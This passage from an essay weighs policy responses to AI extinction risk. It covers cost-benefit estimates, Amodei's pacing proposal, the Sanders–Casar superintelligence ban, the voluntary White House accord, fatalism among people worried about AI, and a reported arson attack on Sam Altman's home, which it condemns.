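Limiting the loss counted in the calculation also helps. If it includes only Americans alive today, eliminating a one-in-a-trillion risk is worth $3,400, and claims about the far future can't raise that figure. Advocates who add trillions of possible future people lose this protection.

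But the objection still applies to some measures, because although a 1% risk isn't tiny, a particular bill's chance of affecting it might be. It also applies to enthusiasts who would build superintelligence at any odds because they consider its benefits boundless. When θ is 0.7, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 99.99% chance of extinction for a 0.01% chance of paradise, because the paradise is infinitely valuable.

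### What delay costs

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feels the harm of delay because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About three million Americans die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a safety measure delays this by a year. The delay leads to 300,000 more deaths. If the measure removes a tenth of a 1% extinction risk, it saves an expected 340,000 lives, slightly more than the delay loses. If the risk is 0.38%, removing a tenth of it saves only 129,000.

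The measure looks better if years of life matter as well as lives. Someone who dies of disease in old age might have gained ten years from a cure, while the average American has about 40 years left. People would then lose three million years of life to the delay, and the measure would save about 14 million at a 1% risk or five million at 0.38%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the benefits of AI are a serious objection only to long delays.

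Whether a delay removes a tenth of the risk also depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't say by how much, and his company would be selling its models during that time.

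### Amodei's pacing plan

At the end of November Amodei set out what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks companies can build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* has a full account of his five principles, which would apply only to the leading companies:

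- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
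- Companies could not go past certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period does well under the rule because it costs little, since companies could keep selling their existing models. If one 90-day wait cost the country $100 billion, which is probably too high, it would have to remove 0.3% of a 1% risk, or 0.8% of a 0.38% risk, to justify that cost. Three months of study by people who can block the next step could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

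It is less certain whether they could block it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but worries that its tests and reports are too weak to constrain companies. He doesn't see how to write a reporting rule that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't game. He also says that the outside evaluators companies have already let in aren't getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. The capability limits, which matter most, have no numbers yet.

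Others object to the power the plan would give officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who hold the off switch. The objection has merit, because a regulator who can stop any frontier model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. But the government already has some of this power, as its June order against two of Anthropic's models showed. A law could limit it by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting companies appeal quickly to a court, and making Congress vote every few years on whether to renew the power. Amodei's plan would be better with such limits.

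The plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

### The Sanders and Casar ban

Casar and Bernie Sanders announced their own bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the department would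 supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Both versions of the bill went to committee in late September.

The ban would cost much more than Amodei's plan, so it needs to remove much more of the risk, and how much it removes depends heavily on other countries. Alexander saw a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a good pause. Suppose a pause costs the United States $1 trillion, removes half the risk if China joins and does nothing if it doesn't. With a 15% chance of China joining, the pause removes 7.5% of the risk on average. At a 1% risk, that reduction is worth about $2.6 trillion, well above the cost, but at 0.38% it is worth slightly less than the cost. If a pause by the United States alone made the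 danger worse, the case would be weaker at both levels of risk.

Under the same assumptions, a pause that began only when China joined would be a much better deal. The expected benefit would be the same, but the country would have only a 15% chance of paying the $1 trillion, so the expected cost would fall to $150 billion. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. Everyone in the debate should answer that question, because the answers would show who thinks a pause would be bad and who thinks the parties wouldn't keep to it.

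The bill also shows how an urgent law can go wrong in its details. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that companies already sell such systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, which probably includes GPT-4, a model from 2023. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune those systems. Unless the bill makes an exception for safety work, a company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already in use might be unable to retrain it.

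Congress could fix these problems with a narrower definition and an exception for repairs. Waiting until nobody feels alarmed would also have a downside. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello. When a legislature has to move quickly, a law with a fixed end date is a reasonable compromise because any mistakes in it will expire with the law.

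### The case for no special measures

The Trump administration has mostly left safety to AI companies. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord at the White House, agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is voluntary, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On the same day he ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Standard reports that a separate executive order rules out mandatory licenses for new models.

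A low probability alone is a weak argument for this policy. Even at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $34 billion. A better argument is that nobody has shown that any measure would work. With only a 1% chance of working, the same measure would be worth $340 million, and one that let China take the lead might do more harm than good. Supporters can also point out that companies already have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

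But liability works badly for this danger. A court can't take more from a company than the company is worth, and after extinction there would be no court. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is less than a two-thousandth of the loss calculated above for Americans alone. A company that considered only its shareholders would therefore take much bigger risks than the public should accept. Amodei also has a point in wanting every frontier company to follow the same rules. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

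The accord could, with little effort, provide some evidence about whether voluntary measures are enough. If the six companies published their audits, outsiders could see within a year whether the companies were finding and fixing serious problems on their own.

### Fatalism and worry

Alarm can also make people less useful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He can't know that it is false, but he is right that it can be self-fulfilling. If everyone who could work on the problem decides that nothing will help, no one will look for a solution, even if one exists.

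Under the rule, a high probability of extinction doesn't justify fatalism, which is a mistake about how much of the risk people can remove. Someone who puts the probability at 90% and thinks a measure would remove a hundredth of that risk has nine times as much reason to support it as someone who starts at 10% and expects the same proportional reduction. The measure is worthless only if it would remove none of the risk, and no one has good evidence for that.

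Amodei also complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest people warning about AI used quasi-religious language and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he says made a backlash inevitable. His view is partly that of an interested party, because those people wanted to stop his business. Still, a demand that fails the rule on most people's estimates of the risk will persuade few of them, and it may make them less willing to listen when the same advocates propose milder measures that would pass.

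Unlike a fatalist, a worried person may still want to help but have no idea how. Reading predictions for ten hours at night doesn't lower the risk, but ten hours of political work might. Suppose a million people each put in ten hours, and together they raise by one percentage point the chance of passing the measure that saves 340,000 lives. That is 3,400 expected lives, worth $34,000 per participant. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that they pick a measure that works. But people who can't find anything like this to do have no reason to keep checking the odds, and can reasonably spend their evenings on something else.

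### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The charges against him include two counts of attempted murder, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

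His alleged motive is the strongest evidence for the charge that doomsday talk invites violence. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that it also called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Fear of AI may not fully explain the attack, as details about his mental health came out at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Two days after the attack, someone in a car apparently fired a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, but Thubron's report doesn't connect them with any view about AI.

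About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and he posted 34 messages there. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other role in the group. The Future of Life Institute also condemned it. Altman wrote that fear about AI is justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*.

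If the prosecutors are right about the document, it's hard to deny that the warnings influenced him. Millions of other people heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and one case can't show how much warnings raise the chance of violence. But an advocate who tells a huge audience that a few named men are about to kill their children should expect a few listeners to conclude that violence is justified, and should say clearly and often that it is wrong.

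Murder is wrong whatever the calculation, and violence would also fail to achieve what its advocates want. Killing one executive would remove almost none of the risk, because the company would appoint another and go on training models. It would also make politicians less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone when they have no peaceful way to be heard. The group has an interest in saying so because it offers such a way, but its moderators were also among the few people who had noticed Moreno-Gama and told him to stop.
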